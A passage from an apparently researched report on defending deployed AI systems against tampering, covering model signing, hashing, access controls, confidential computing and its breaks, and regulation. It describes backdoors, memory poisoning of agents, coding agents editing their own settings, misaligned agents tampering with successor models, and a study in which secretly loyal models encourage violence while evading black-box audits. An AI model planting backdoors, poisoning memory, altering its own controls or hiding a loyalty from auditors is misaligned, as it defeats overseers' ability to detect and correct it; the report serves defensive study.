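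The certificate only establishes who signed. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore requires the recipient to supply both the expected identity and the login service that should vouch for it. OpenSSF says that in an experiment with Kaggle, a model-hosting site, signatures tied to authors' identities meant users no longer had to guess whether a model came from Meta or a spoofed account. But users still need to know Meta's real identity. Someone who had mistaken PoisonGPT's "EleuterAI" page for EleutherAI's might have copied the expected identity from that page, and the check would have passed.

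Sigstore has also had a serious flaw, which the security company Chainguard disclosed on 3 December 2026. According to Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, Sigstore accepted a degenerate public key for which one fixed 64-byte signature is valid for every message. An attacker who stole one login token could obtain a certificate for this key and keep signing new files indefinitely, because Sigstore's handling of timestamps made the signatures appear to fall within the certificate's ten-minute validity period. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and the maintainers released fixes the same day. Operators who have not updated their checking software may still be exposed.

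### Who signs and who verifies

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite language models, though its *Granite trust, safety and security* still calls signing an experimental feature. IBM signs Granite versions up to 4.2 with a Sigstore identity and versions from 5.0 with a certificate from DigiCert, a commercial certificate authority. There seems to be no published count of how many public models are signed. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that many model repositories offer only limited cryptographic assurance of where a model came from, and that companies rarely record how they alter models after downloading them.

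NVIDIA instructs users to download the certificate for checking signatures from the same service that supplies the models and the signatures, so an intruder who controlled that service could replace all three. A user who had kept a copy of the certificate from an earlier download, or got it by another route, would notice the change.

Far less is known about who checks signatures, and the evidence is discouraging. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public code for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged as unsafe, and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in 5,040 projects. They then used software to extract recurring patterns in how 1,156 Python files from 817 projects load the models. None of the patterns included a check of where the model came from. Some developers had also switched on a setting that lets a downloaded model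 run its own code.

These projects are probably worse than average at verifying models, since all of them used a flagged model. The method finds only recurring patterns, so it would miss a few careful projects, and it also misses checks in companies' private release processes. The result is good evidence that ordinary loading code doesn't verify models, but it doesn't show how often companies that run models commercially verify them.

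AI assistants now install a lot of software themselves, and they don't seem to be more careful than people. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) tested assistants built on six models as they installed research software. None ran a verification command, including those built on the most expensive hosted model, which cost 70 times as much as the cheapest. The study recommends building the check into the program that runs the assistant instead of relying on the model to do it.

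When a model has no signature, an operator can at least compare its weights with those of a known model. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit does this to decide whether two models share an origin. Help Net Security reports that the kit relies partly on features that survive fine-tuning. These help trace a model of unknown origin, but they make the kit a poor test for tampering. If someone put a backdoor in seven neurons of a copy, the kit would probably still report that the copy and the clean model share an origin.

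### The verifier in the BADENGRAM paper

In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel and colleagues built a verifier to detect their own attack on a model's built-in memory. The publisher signs a manifest that lists the hash of every checkpoint file in an approved version of the model. If the memory table is a separate download, the manifest also records which version of the model it belongs with. Otherwise, an attacker could pair a genuine table with a genuine model it doesn't belong with.

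The researchers ran the verifier on the full checkpoint of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. It accepted the clean, signed version, but after they installed the backdoor, it rejected the checkpoint and flagged exactly the six altered tensors (blocks of weights).

Testing one accepted checkpoint and one rejected checkpoint would be weak evidence for most detectors, because a subtler attack can fool them. But a hash comparison detects any change to the bytes, however little it affects the model. The test is useful because it shows that the manifest covered the right files. Flagging the tensors by name also helps, because a changed file hash alone would only identify a file of many gigabytes.

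The paper lists three things the verifier doesn't detect: a model that was malicious when its publisher signed it, a compromise of the signing or build system, and a change made after the check. A compromised signing or build system matters in the paper's scenario, where an attacker can "rewrite and re-sign" the checkpoint files through a compromised registry, mirror or build process. An operator who insists on the publisher's key will reject files signed with another key, but if the attacker controls the publisher's build process, the signature is genuine and the verifier accepts the files.

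### Checking large models quickly

Each step of SHA-256 needs the result of the one before, so a computer can't split one file among many processors, and the time grows in proportion to the file's size. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that hashing GPT2-XL, which has about 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds on a server's main processor (CPU). At four bytes per parameter, the model is 6.4 gigabytes. At the same speed, a 100-gigabyte model would take almost seven minutes.

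A Merkle tree lets software hash the parts of a file in any order. The software cuts the data into blocks and hashes each one separately. It then hashes the results in pairs and repeats this until a single hash is left. A GPU can hash thousands of blocks at once. With blocks of 8,192 bytes, a 100-gigabyte model has about 12 million blocks and its tree has 24 levels, so after a change to one block the software recomputes only that block's hash and the 24 above it. The final hash differs from the plain SHA-256 of the file, so the publisher must use the same method when signing.

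Gan and Ghodsi tested this on an RTX A6000, the workstation card used in the Rowhammer experiments, against a 64-core CPU. Their fastest version was 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU. The speedup was largest for SHA-3, a newer hash function. For SHA-256 it was at most 30 times, because modern CPUs have special instructions for that function. The largest model they tested was GPT2-XL, which is tiny by current standards.

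Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, consider much larger models, but their figures are estimates, not measured times. They estimate that checking a 100-gigabyte model takes several minutes on a CPU and seconds on a GPU. They also estimate that a CPU would need 50 to 100 hours to check 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each. That is 1.4 to 2.8 gigabytes per second, a speed at which 100 gigabytes would take 36 to 72 seconds, so the two CPU estimates don't quite agree. Either delay matters little for a server that starts once a month. It matters more for a service that starts new servers whenever demand rises, or for an operator who wants to repeat the check often.

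Hashing the model on the GPU is faster and can also catch tampering that a CPU check would miss. In an ordinary check, the CPU hashes the model in main memory and then sends it to the GPU to run. An attacker with access to the GPU's memory or its connection to the CPU could alter the model after the check and before the first answer. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. If the GPU hashes the copy in its own memory, it checks the same bytes that it will use.

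Spoczynski and Melara overstate their case when they write that this design eliminates the gap, because someone can still change the weights after the check, as the attacks on loaded models showed. The sample code in their paper doesn't close the gap either. It reads the file once to hash it on the GPU, then again from disk to load the model, so a change between the two reads would go undetected. The code is abbreviated, and a finished product might well do better. *Sentry* avoids the problem of the two reads by hashing the weights where they already sit in the GPU's memory.

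An intruder with full control of the machine could make the checking software report success every time. Spoczynski and Melara address this with attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about the software it has loaded. But their comparison lists hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification as future features that depend on Intel's TDX Connect, a technology for extending a protected area of the main processor to the GPU.

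### What a signature leaves out

A signature proves who published a model and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model is harmless. Das's central point in the talk on Cisco's security model is that existing standards identify the publisher, but none describes what is inside the signed weights. If a dishonest employee plants a backdoor in a model before release, the model still gets a genuine signature.

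The best response is to sign records of how a model was made as well as its files. Nesbitt's survey of software registries, *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (2026), describes provenance attestations, which are signed statements naming the source code and the automated process that produced a file. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, proposes similar records for AI in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), and Maruseac and colleagues plan to add details such as training data and hardware to the OpenSSF format. Such records would not reveal a backdoor, but they would help an investigator find where it came from and how many other models came out of the same process. Das suggests also recording a model's structure and scanning its weights before release. Das reports that the scanner located the inserted layer without error, but only for the attack it was tested on.

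A stolen signing key defeats the check completely, because the thief's signature is as valid as the owner's. Nesbitt notes a similar problem with registries that sign every upload, where a release uploaded with a stolen token gets the same signature as a genuine one. Sigstore's short-lived keys give a thief less time to use them, and its log can expose the theft. An operator can also require a provenance attestation, which a thief working from a laptop couldn't easily supply. None of these measures helps if an intruder has taken over the publisher's automated release process, which will then sign and attest the malicious model as usual. Publishers therefore have to protect the release process as carefully as the key.

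Checking the stored files cannot detect changes made after the model is loaded. The check can be repeated on the loaded copy, and hashing on the GPU makes this practical. This would catch flipped bits in the weights, but it would miss GPUBreach's change to the library that multiplies the matrices and BlockJack's change to the table that assigns memory to customers. Detecting those changes would also require hashing the serving software and its tables, and some of the tables change with every request.

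The Weight Custody Manifest, a newer standard from the company OPAQUE, makes the check impossible to skip by keeping the weights encrypted until the machine proves that it is running approved software. The machine gets a one-time challenge from a separate server, and its hardware signs a statement that combines the challenge with a measurement of the running program. The server releases the decryption key only if everything matches. OPAQUE built this to stop customers from copying a model, but it would also keep the model from running on a machine whose software an intruder had changed before launch. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports two limits. The 91 public tests use synthetic evidence and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Also, an attacker who extracts a key from the hardware, as researchers have done with physical attacks,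 can produce valid signatures.

Altered computation graphs, such as ShadowLogic's, are easier to deal with, because a manifest that hashes whole files covers the graph if one of those files contains it. Schulz and colleagues also recommend a public registry of graph hashes for trusted releases, and automatic comparisons each time a company redeploys a model. The registry would help most with models whose publishers don't sign them, though somebody would have to vouch for its entries.

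A model's signature stays valid after the publisher releases a newer version, so an intruder could switch the system back to an older model and that model would still pass every check. To prevent this, the operator needs a separate signed record of which version is current, and the server must refuse anything older.

Many operators also change models for legitimate reasons, such as fine-tuning or compressing them, after which the original publisher's signature no longer applies. The operator then has to sign the new version, which Spoczynski and Melara consider a major burden for companies with many variants. If a volunteer compressed the model, as with many of the GGUF files on Hugging Face, a signature can show at most that the volunteer released the file.

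### Signing prompts and document stores

A system prompt is short and changes perhaps a few times a month, so signing it is practical. A developer proposes a change, a second person approves it, and the release process signs the new text with a version number. The host verifies the signature each time it loads the prompt, and uses the last approved version if the check fails. The same method works for text templates, tool lists and routing thresholds. If the host fills in a date or a user's name, the release process can sign the fixed text and leave the blanks unsigned.

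In the cases described earlier, signing would have made unauthorized changes harder. Someone who rewrote Lilli's prompts through the flaw in its database could not have given them a valid signature unless the signing key was in the same database. At xAI, whoever changed Grok's prompt at 3:15 in the morning would have needed to get the change signed through the release process. However, signing can slow urgent corrections. A company that discovers its chatbot giving dangerous advice wants to correct the prompt within minutes, but an intruder could also use an emergency route that skips the second approval. Logging every emergency signature and alerting other staff would limit the damage without slowing the correction.

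Document stores change constantly and may hold millions of passages, but the mathematics for signing them exists. Gan and Ghodsi use a lattice hash for datasets, which adds up the hashes of the individual items:

H = h(M₁) + h(M₂) + … + h(Mₖ), keeping the remainder after division by q.

Suppose the four genuine leave passages from the earlier example have hashes 41, 17, 88 and 63, and q is 100. The sum is 209, so H is 9. When the personnel department updates the year-end rules and their hash changes from 88 to 25, the software can update H without rereading the other passages. It subtracts 88 from H and adds 25, giving −54, which is 46 modulo 100. If an intruder instead deletes the year-end rules, the remaining hashes add up to 121, which leaves 21 and doesn't match the signed value of 9. Signing each passage separately would not reveal the deletion, since the three remaining signatures would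 all be valid. In practice H must be far longer than two digits, or an attacker could add passages chosen to bring the total back to its signed value.

Recomputing the total for every question would be too slow, so the host would also need a quick way to check the few passages it retrieves. With a Merkle tree, the host can check one passage in a store of about a million against the signed top of the tree, using 20 other hashes. Each passage's hash should cover its embedding as well as its text, because an intruder could keep the passage out of search results by altering only the embedding.

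Deciding who signs is harder. If the overnight job that copies the company wiki signs everything it copies, the signatures prove that each passage came from that job. They would expose text that an intruder wrote directly to the database, but not the line from the employee who adds Company X to the purchasing page as the approved supplier, because the job would sign it that night. Agent memory has the same problem, since the agent's host would sign the false address in the GhostWriter email just as it would sign a true one.

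If a person had to approve every passage, the assistant could not keep up with the company's documents. A company could require approval for only a small set of the most important pages, such as purchasing rules and payment details, and have the assistant answer questions on those subjects only from approved passages. For the rest of the store, signatures are mainly useful as a record of which account or job wrote each entry and when.

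## Limiting who and what can make changes

Signing lets an operator reject a model or prompt that somebody has changed without approval. Permissions limit who can make or approve a change.

### Model weights

Very few accounts need write access to a company's model weights. Engineers can hand each new checkpoint to an automated release service, which can be the only account allowed to write to the store of approved models. The serving machines only need to read from the store. An intruder who takes over a serving machine can then copy the checkpoint but can't overwrite the stored version, and the next restart loads the approved model.

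The risk of a stolen login rises with the number of people who have permission to make changes. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance, over a year, of stealing any one engineer's login. If 40 engineers can write to the store, the chance of stealing at least one of their logins is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. With four engineers it is about 19%. If every change also needs a second engineer's approval, the attacker must steal two logins, which lowers the risk to 1.4% with four engineers but only to 60% with 40. These figures assume that the thefts are independent, which is often untrue because one malicious program can infect a whole team. They still suggest that a company should reduce the number of people with permission before it adds a second approver.

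Banerjee and Aarne want several people to approve a model before it goes into production, and an independent check that the deployed copy matches the approved checkpoint. They also want a log of who approved the model, what tests it went through and how it is supposed to behave. Zeng and colleagues worry that a lone employee could edit a model before release. Two-person approval would make this harder, but the second person has to compare the file with the one that training produced. A seven-neuron backdoor may barely change a model's test scores, so an approver who sees only the scores would probably let it through. The weights keep changing during training, so there is no fixed file to compare with, and Banerjee and Aarne consider that stage significantly harder to protect.

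Permissions on stored files don't protect the loaded copy, which Eclypsium altered in its demonstration. They also wouldn't have helped a company that installed PoisonGPT by mistake, unless an approver had noticed the misspelled name. Operators should also block ordinary users from using the serving program's functions for adding and deleting models.

### Prompts and settings

McKinsey's Lilli kept its system prompts in the same database as its users' chats, so a flaw in the code that saved searches put both at risk. Storing the prompts in a separate database with its own login would have protected them from that flaw. A simpler fix is to keep one database but give the web application an account that can add rows to the table of searches and only read the table of prompts. The database would then reject a command to rewrite a prompt, even if the application still had the flaw.

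Preventing changes like the one made to Grok's prompt in May 2025 requires a different control, because whoever made it apparently already had access. A written review rule can't stop an employee who can edit the live prompt. If the host had been set to reject any version that a second person hadn't approved, the May change would have been blocked, unless whoever made it had found an accomplice. That control might not have stopped the February change, which reviewers reportedly missed. Reviewers are more likely to catch such changes if they see the exact words that differ, along with the assistant's answers to a fixed set of questions before and after the change. For Grok, that set should have included questions about xAI's owner.

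Controls on prompts also help against backdoored models. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a malicious system prompt could contain a backdoor's trigger. An attacker normally has to get the trigger into each victim's input, but someone who can edit the system prompt can put it in front of every question. The trigger might be a meaningless phrase, so a reviewer should ask about any text in a prompt that has no obvious purpose.

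Coding agents are harder to protect because they can often edit their own settings, as Codex did in Forever Security's tests. Storing the settings under an account that the agent can't write to would have blocked that step. This protection would be weaker against the Haiou bundle, which developers install deliberately, because they often have administrator rights on their own computers and many would approve an installer's request to use them.

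### Documents and memory

An assistant's access to documents can depend on their source. A company might let its assistant answer questions about suppliers only from pages that the purchasing department alone can edit. An employee in another department could still write a page saying that Company X is the approved supplier, but the assistant wouldn't use it. The same separation would weaken Park's attack on vector databases, in which anyone who can post a comment can get their text into other people's search results. The service would keep public comments in their own collection and exclude that collection from searches where accuracy matters.

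Rights can also depend on the user. The MINJA attack, in which an ordinary user got a medical agent to confuse two patients, works because all users share one memory. If each user had a separate memory, the attacker's false records would affect only the attacker. But the agent could no longer use what it learned in one doctor's session to help another doctor. Sharing only records that staff have approved would keep part of that benefit.

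Separate memories wouldn't stop GhostWriter, since the false address arrives in the victim's own email. The host could instead let the agent use an outside email to answer the current question but ask the user before the agent saves anything from it. The host would then have to know where each statement came from, and Dash and colleagues found that current agents can't track this reliably. An agent may summarise an email and then save the summary as its own observation. A stricter rule would treat everything an agent saves in a session as no more trustworthy than the least trustworthy text it read in that session. That would catch the false address, but it would also hold back many useful notes, because an agent that handles email reads text from strangers all day.

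An operator can't limit who changes a store it doesn't control, such as Wikipedia. Access rights inside a database don't help if the software runs an attacker's code before it checks them, as the flawed version of ChromaDB did. The operator could have limited that risk by keeping the server off the public internet.

### Products that change every day

Many companies adjust their prompts daily and update their documents every few minutes, so they have good reason to resist anything that delays each change. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of their proposed measures impose a significant "productivity tax" and that this friction prevents companies from adopting them. They say researchers should look for easier versions.

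Reviewing changes often takes little time. Ten prompt changes a day at ten minutes each would take 100 minutes. Waiting for approval is a bigger problem, especially when the only available reviewer is asleep. A company can reduce delays by requiring advance approval only for changes that could do serious harm, such as a new tool, a new address for the model or an edit to the prompt's rules on payments. Smaller changes can go live at once, and a second person can review them the same day.

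Whether a change is exempt should depend on what the new text allows the assistant to do, not on how few users it reaches. Developers like to try new prompts on 1% of users first, but a careful hijacker may want to reach only a few chosen people.

Review also gets worse as volume grows. A reviewer who approves 60 harmless edits in a row is unlikely to read the next one closely, so requiring approval for everything can weaken the review of important changes. But loosening permissions to move faster, as Binance did during its AI push, is also risky.

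### The people who run the controls

The person who administers the approval system may be able to create a second account and use it to approve their own changes. A database administrator can usually write to a table that is read-only for everyone else. Companies can apply the two-person rule to changes in the approval system, choose approvers from different teams, and send logs to write-once storage that administrators can't edit. Two administrators could still collude, but a dishonest one would have to risk approaching a colleague.

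The operating system enforces file permissions, so someone who controls how the machine starts, as some administrators do, can get around them. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 flaws that the company's security researchers found in widely used software for baseboard management controllers (BMCs), one of the two entry points for Eclypsium's attack. The researchers built nine working attacks. Through the BMC, they changed how a server started up and got a command line on it without any of its passwords. They also showed that they could turn off Secure Boot, which is meant to prevent a computer from starting with unapproved software. NVIDIA advises operators to put BMCs on an isolated network and monitor them for changes.

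Executives who can override the controls are harder to constrain, and they can claim a business reason for unusual access. Banerjee and Aarne compare this danger to the Volkswagen emissions fraud and Enron, where people with concentrated power faced little accountability. They also worry about junior engineers, who handle the weights directly and attract less attention. The law may not deter either group much. As far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested whether the main US computer crime statute applies to employees who subvert a model using access their employer gave them.

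AI agents can be insiders too. Banerjee and Aarne include misaligned agents among the possible attackers, because AI companies use models to write code and want them to do research, which could allow a model to tamper with its successor's training. They thought models at the time probably couldn't do this, but models have improved considerably since. A company should therefore not count an agent as one of its two approvers. If one agent proposes a harmful change and a copy of the same model reviews it, the copy may be misled in the same way. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI systems from several developers and use them to check one another's work.

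### Confidential computing and attestation

Confidential computing is meant to let people use a machine without having to trust those who run it. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe the usual arrangement, which combines Intel's TDX technology with a protected mode on Nvidia's GPUs. It can be used with model weights that the operator has encrypted in advance.

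1. The server starts a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the server's own operating system never has.
2. As the virtual machine loads, the processor hashes its software into a running measurement, Mₙ = H(Mₙ₋₁, cₙ), where H is the hash function and cₙ is the nth piece of software. A change to any piece, or to their order, gives a different final value.
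3. The GPU produces its own signed report of its firmware and mode, and the virtual machine checks this before sending it any data.
4. The hardware signs the measurement with a key whose certificate leads back to the manufacturer. This signed statement is the attestation.
5. A separate key server compares the measurement with a list of approved values. If it finds a match, it sends the key that decrypts the model's weights.

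The server's administrator creates the virtual machine and could put anything in it. *PAL*M* (2026), a paper on attesting the properties of AI models, therefore treats a new virtual machine as untrusted until somebody has checked its measurement. If an intruder adds a line to the serving program before launch, the measurement changes, the key server refuses to release the decryption key, and the weights stay encrypted. After launch, the encryption of the virtual machine's memory should prevent the server's administrator, or an intruder with the same powers, from altering the model there.

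### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid ran the same models with the protection on and off, using one server with eight Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) GPUs. With well-tuned software, the protected system was about 1–3% slower at answering requests. With standard software, it could be 30–40% slower. Training on all eight GPUs took 10–13% more time or compute for the same work.

Most of the difference between tuned and standard software comes from the commands that the main processor sends to the GPU. Each command took 3.45 microseconds without the protection and 15.7 with it, because the protection encrypts the link between the two chips. One step of a test program needed about 181 commands, and its time rose from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. When the researchers recorded all 181 in advance and launched them as one, the step took 2,500 microseconds without the protection and 2,589 with it,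 an increase of 4%. Bundling the commands therefore removed nearly all of the slowdown, although the extra time per command accounts for only about three-fifths of it, so something else must have contributed.

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a company that probably benefits from a low figure. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), by Wang, Waqas and Smith of Mozilla, reports a larger slowdown on an older GPU. Total output fell by a reported 17.7% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 21.1% for one with 30 billion. These percentages are too high because the researchers divided the loss by the protected speed instead of the normal speed. The correct figures are 15.0% and 17.5%. Users also waited 22% and 28% longer for the first word of an answer. The researchers suggest reserving 15–25% more capacity.

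Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a performance loss of 4–8% on the same type of GPU, and less with larger workloads. The three studies used different models and software, so their results aren't directly comparable. Together they suggest that performance loss is a weak reason to reject the protection on current GPUs if the operator has engineers who can tune the software.

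### How researchers have broken it

XCA's *Mior* (September 2026) described how to attack SEV-SNP, AMD's version of the technology, without physical access. When a server starts, a security processor on the chip sets up a table that records which virtual machine owns each part of the memory. The attackers controlled the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, and made the security processor read from and write to a device of their own instead of the real memory. The setup checks passed, but the real table was never properly set up. The hypervisor could then read and change the protected memory, or forge attestations. This is serious because SEV-SNP is supposed to defend against a compromised hypervisor.

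*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on both Intel and AMD systems that uses a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module. The board makes the module discard chosen writes, so the processor later reads old data. The old data still decrypts correctly, and the processor can't tell that it is out of date. On Intel TDX, the researchers used this to put a protected virtual machine into debug mode and forge attestations. DDRop is good evidence against Asad and Grunseid's claim that the hardware detects replayed data.

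According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the attack requires a board that costs less than $200, control of the server's software and brief physical access. No simple software update can fix the weakness. Intel and AMD replied that they don't promise to prevent physical attacks. That doesn't reassure a company that rents its servers, because the cloud provider's staff have physical access, and the company may be using confidential computing so that it doesn't have to trust them. An outside hijacker would probably need help from one of those staff.

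An earlier physical attack, TEE.fail, also worked on the DDR5 memory in recent servers. SecurityWeek quotes the TEE.fail researchers as saying that the attack also breaks attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, because the GPU's protection relies on the virtual machine's. A forged attestation could lead the key server to release the weights to an unprotected machine, where the attacker could copy or alter them.

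Even a genuine attestation can mislead the user. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports on work by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that a user's software can check a legitimate server's attestation and then send its encrypted data to a malicious server. This can happen because the attestation identifies the software a server runs but not the particular machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. The flaw affects the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages with AI. A hijacker who diverted a connection could presumably also write the replies.

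### What an attestation cannot show

The measurement describes the software at launch, so it doesn't change if an attacker later exploits a flaw in the serving program. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge (2025)*, a security analysis of Nvidia's system, notes that the virtual machine has full power to configure the GPU. An attacker who gets into the virtual machine may therefore gain control of the GPU too.

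Like a signature, an attestation doesn't show how a model behaves, so it won't reveal a backdoor that was already in the checkpoint when the operator approved it. The GPU's report covers its firmware and mode but not the weights it loads afterwards, so the software in the virtual machine has to check the weights. That software also has to check prompts and documents that the host fetches after launch. If the measured software refuses unsigned prompts, the attestation at least shows that this check was in place.

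Attestation could still help people outside the company. Banerjee and Aarne propose that AI companies prove to users which model and system prompt are in use. If the attestation covered the prompt and nobody had broken the hardware's protection, it could show whether Grok uses the text that xAI promised to publish. It wouldn't expose an executive who had secretly approved a biased model, because that model would be on the approved list.

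### Security levels for theft and for tampering

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which is about theft, defines security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop. Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to add protections against tampering to the top three levels. They describe the attackers as follows.

| Level | Attackers | People | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | About 10 | Up to $1 million |
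| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber agencies | About 100, for a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000, for several years | Nearly $1 billion |

The standard would be voluntary. It would start with SL3, since Banerjee and Aarne think the higher levels need more research. It would cover two-person approval, monitoring for insiders, regular hash checks of deployed weights, and attestation of models and prompts.

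They consider states the most likely attackers and rank criminals low, arguing that tampering pays much less than theft or ransomware. That is plausible for the weights of a leading model but less convincing for a company's assistant that can approve payments, where a small change to the prompt or memory might earn a criminal a great deal.

Several controls protect against both theft and hijacking. Thieves and hijackers both need an account with access, so having fewer accounts and monitoring insiders better makes either attack harder. Confidential computing is meant to prevent both reading and writing. Other controls help against only one of the attacks. A serving machine with read-only permission can't overwrite the stored weights, but an intruder can still copy them from it. Hash checks detect tampering but don't prevent theft.

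The two aims sometimes conflict. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping copies of training data in several locations, so that tampering with one copy doesn't ruin the rest, but each copy is another place the data could be stolen from. They also recommend that different teams build separate parts of the filters that remove poisoned data, so that no insider understands the whole. They admit that this gives more power to the few people who do understand it. It also leaves fewer colleagues able to notice a harmful change by one of those people.

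No one can judge these levels properly until someone attacks a company that claims to meet them. Banerjee and Aarne propose that US intelligence agencies try to break into AI companies' systems and that specialist firms try to plant backdoors in replica models. They cite as precedent a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency (NSA) team, using only publicly available tools, exposed weaknesses in military networks and critical infrastructure.

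### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing a general legal duty to prevent hijacking. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". The measures must suit the risks, and the article lists threats such as poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components. It doesn't mention altered prompts or document stores, though its general wording seems broad enough to include them. It also doesn't require particular controls, such as two-person approval.

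The article refers to "third parties", and *Recital 76*, which explains the article's purpose, refers to "malicious third parties". An engineer at the company that built the system is not obviously a third party, so it is unclear whether the article would cover an employee who secretly rewrites a prompt.

Nobody has to comply with Article 15 yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, applies them from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive areas, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement among the sensitive areas, and adds that the dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready. An assistant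 that only answers questions about leave is probably not high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants probably is.

Systems already in use before those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company could keep an old system with weak controls outside the rules by avoiding significant design changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

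Recent US measures concentrate on government and defence, and Eclypsium's *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises several. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directs the defence department, the NSA and the cyber security agency CISA to prioritise defending national security systems that host advanced AI. A presidential memorandum signed three days later aims to prevent any company or foreign adversary from disabling, degrading or modifying a system in military use without authority. This includes the system's own supplier, who would not normally be a third party under Article 15. The defence budget law for 2026 calls for security rules on the AI that the department buys, including protection against tampering. Eclypsium's document is a sales brochure for a product that Eclypsium says meets these requirements, so it probably emphasises hardware more than the measures do.

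Guidance from security agencies is more specific than Article 15 about what operators should do. For example, the Australian Signals Directorate advises putting model weights under two-person control, which a company could adopt immediately, but this advice is not binding.

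## Detecting an altered system and restoring it

Signatures and access controls sometimes fail to prevent a change, and the operator then has to detect it. The simplest method is to ask the live system a fixed set of questions every day and compare its answers with those recorded when staff approved it. For the staff assistant, the set might contain 1,000 questions about leave, expenses and suppliers, along with the tool requests the assistant should make in response.

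A model can word the same answer in many ways, so comparing the exact text would raise constant false alarms. Comparing the important facts, such as the number of days' leave or the supplier named, works better. This would expose a swapped model that gets the booking tool's format wrong, flipped bits that ruin accuracy, or a prompt that pushes one pension provider in every answer. Users often notice such crude changes themselves, as Grok's users did.

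### How many questions it takes

Suppose a hidden behaviour appears on a fraction p of all questions. One random question misses it with probability 1 − p, so the chance that n random questions trigger it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If one question in 10,000 triggers the behaviour, the chance of finding it with 1,000 random questions is only about 9.5%. To have a 95% chance, the operator has to ask roughly 30,000 questions.

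A search for hidden behaviour needs new questions each time. If none of 1,000 questions triggers the behaviour today, the same questions won't trigger it tomorrow unless somebody changes the system overnight. Repeating a fixed set is good for detecting changes to the answers it covers.

Users ask far more questions than testers do. If an altered system gave the attacker's answer to one prompt in 10,000, about 50 of the 500,000 prompts that McKinsey's Lilli receives each month would get that answer, while 1,000 random tests would probably find nothing.

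Even these figures overstate how well the tests work, because they assume that the tester recognises every bad answer. A recommendation of Company X can look reasonable, and if the tester spots only one bad answer in five, 95% certainty takes about 150,000 questions. The formula also assumes that test questions resemble the ones that trigger the behaviour. When the trigger is a nonsense phrase that only the attacker knows, p is practically zero for any question a tester would write.

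### Secret loyalties

A tester can improve the odds of detecting an altered system by guessing what a hijacker might want and asking about that. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measured how much such guesses help detect a narrow form of secret loyalty, the threat that Banerjee and Aarne fear most. Researchers call the person or organisation that a secretly loyal model serves its principal.

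Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned three Qwen-2.5-Instruct models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to favour one politician. When a user held extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. It refused if the same kind of user's plans would help a different politician, and otherwise behaved like an ordinary assistant. In new test conversations where the user's extreme views would help the favoured politician, each model encouraged the user to act about 70% of the time. It did so in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that didn't meet this condition, and at most 1% of those about another politician.

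The researchers then ran black-box audits, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. They used five scripted techniques. The first asks the model about its loyalties. A second supplies the start of its answer for it to continue, and a third does the same with its private reasoning. A fourth drops the chat format and has the model complete a piece of text, and the last has it write both sides of a conversation. The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditor in which one AI converses with the model and another scores the conversations. They repeated the audits with five levels of prior knowledge.

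| What the auditor knows | Scripted techniques | Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Loyalty never appeared |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | Loyalty never appeared |
| The condition that activates the loyalty | 0% | Loyalty never appeared |
| The politician | 0–17%, depending on model and technique | Scores close to those of untrained models |
| Both | Little more than asking for the behaviour | Loyalty appeared in 40–50% of conversations |

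Each scripted figure comes from 30 answers. By the formula above, a technique that finds nothing in 30 tries might still succeed nearly 10% of the time. But all five techniques found nothing at the first three levels, so the audits were at best very weak there.

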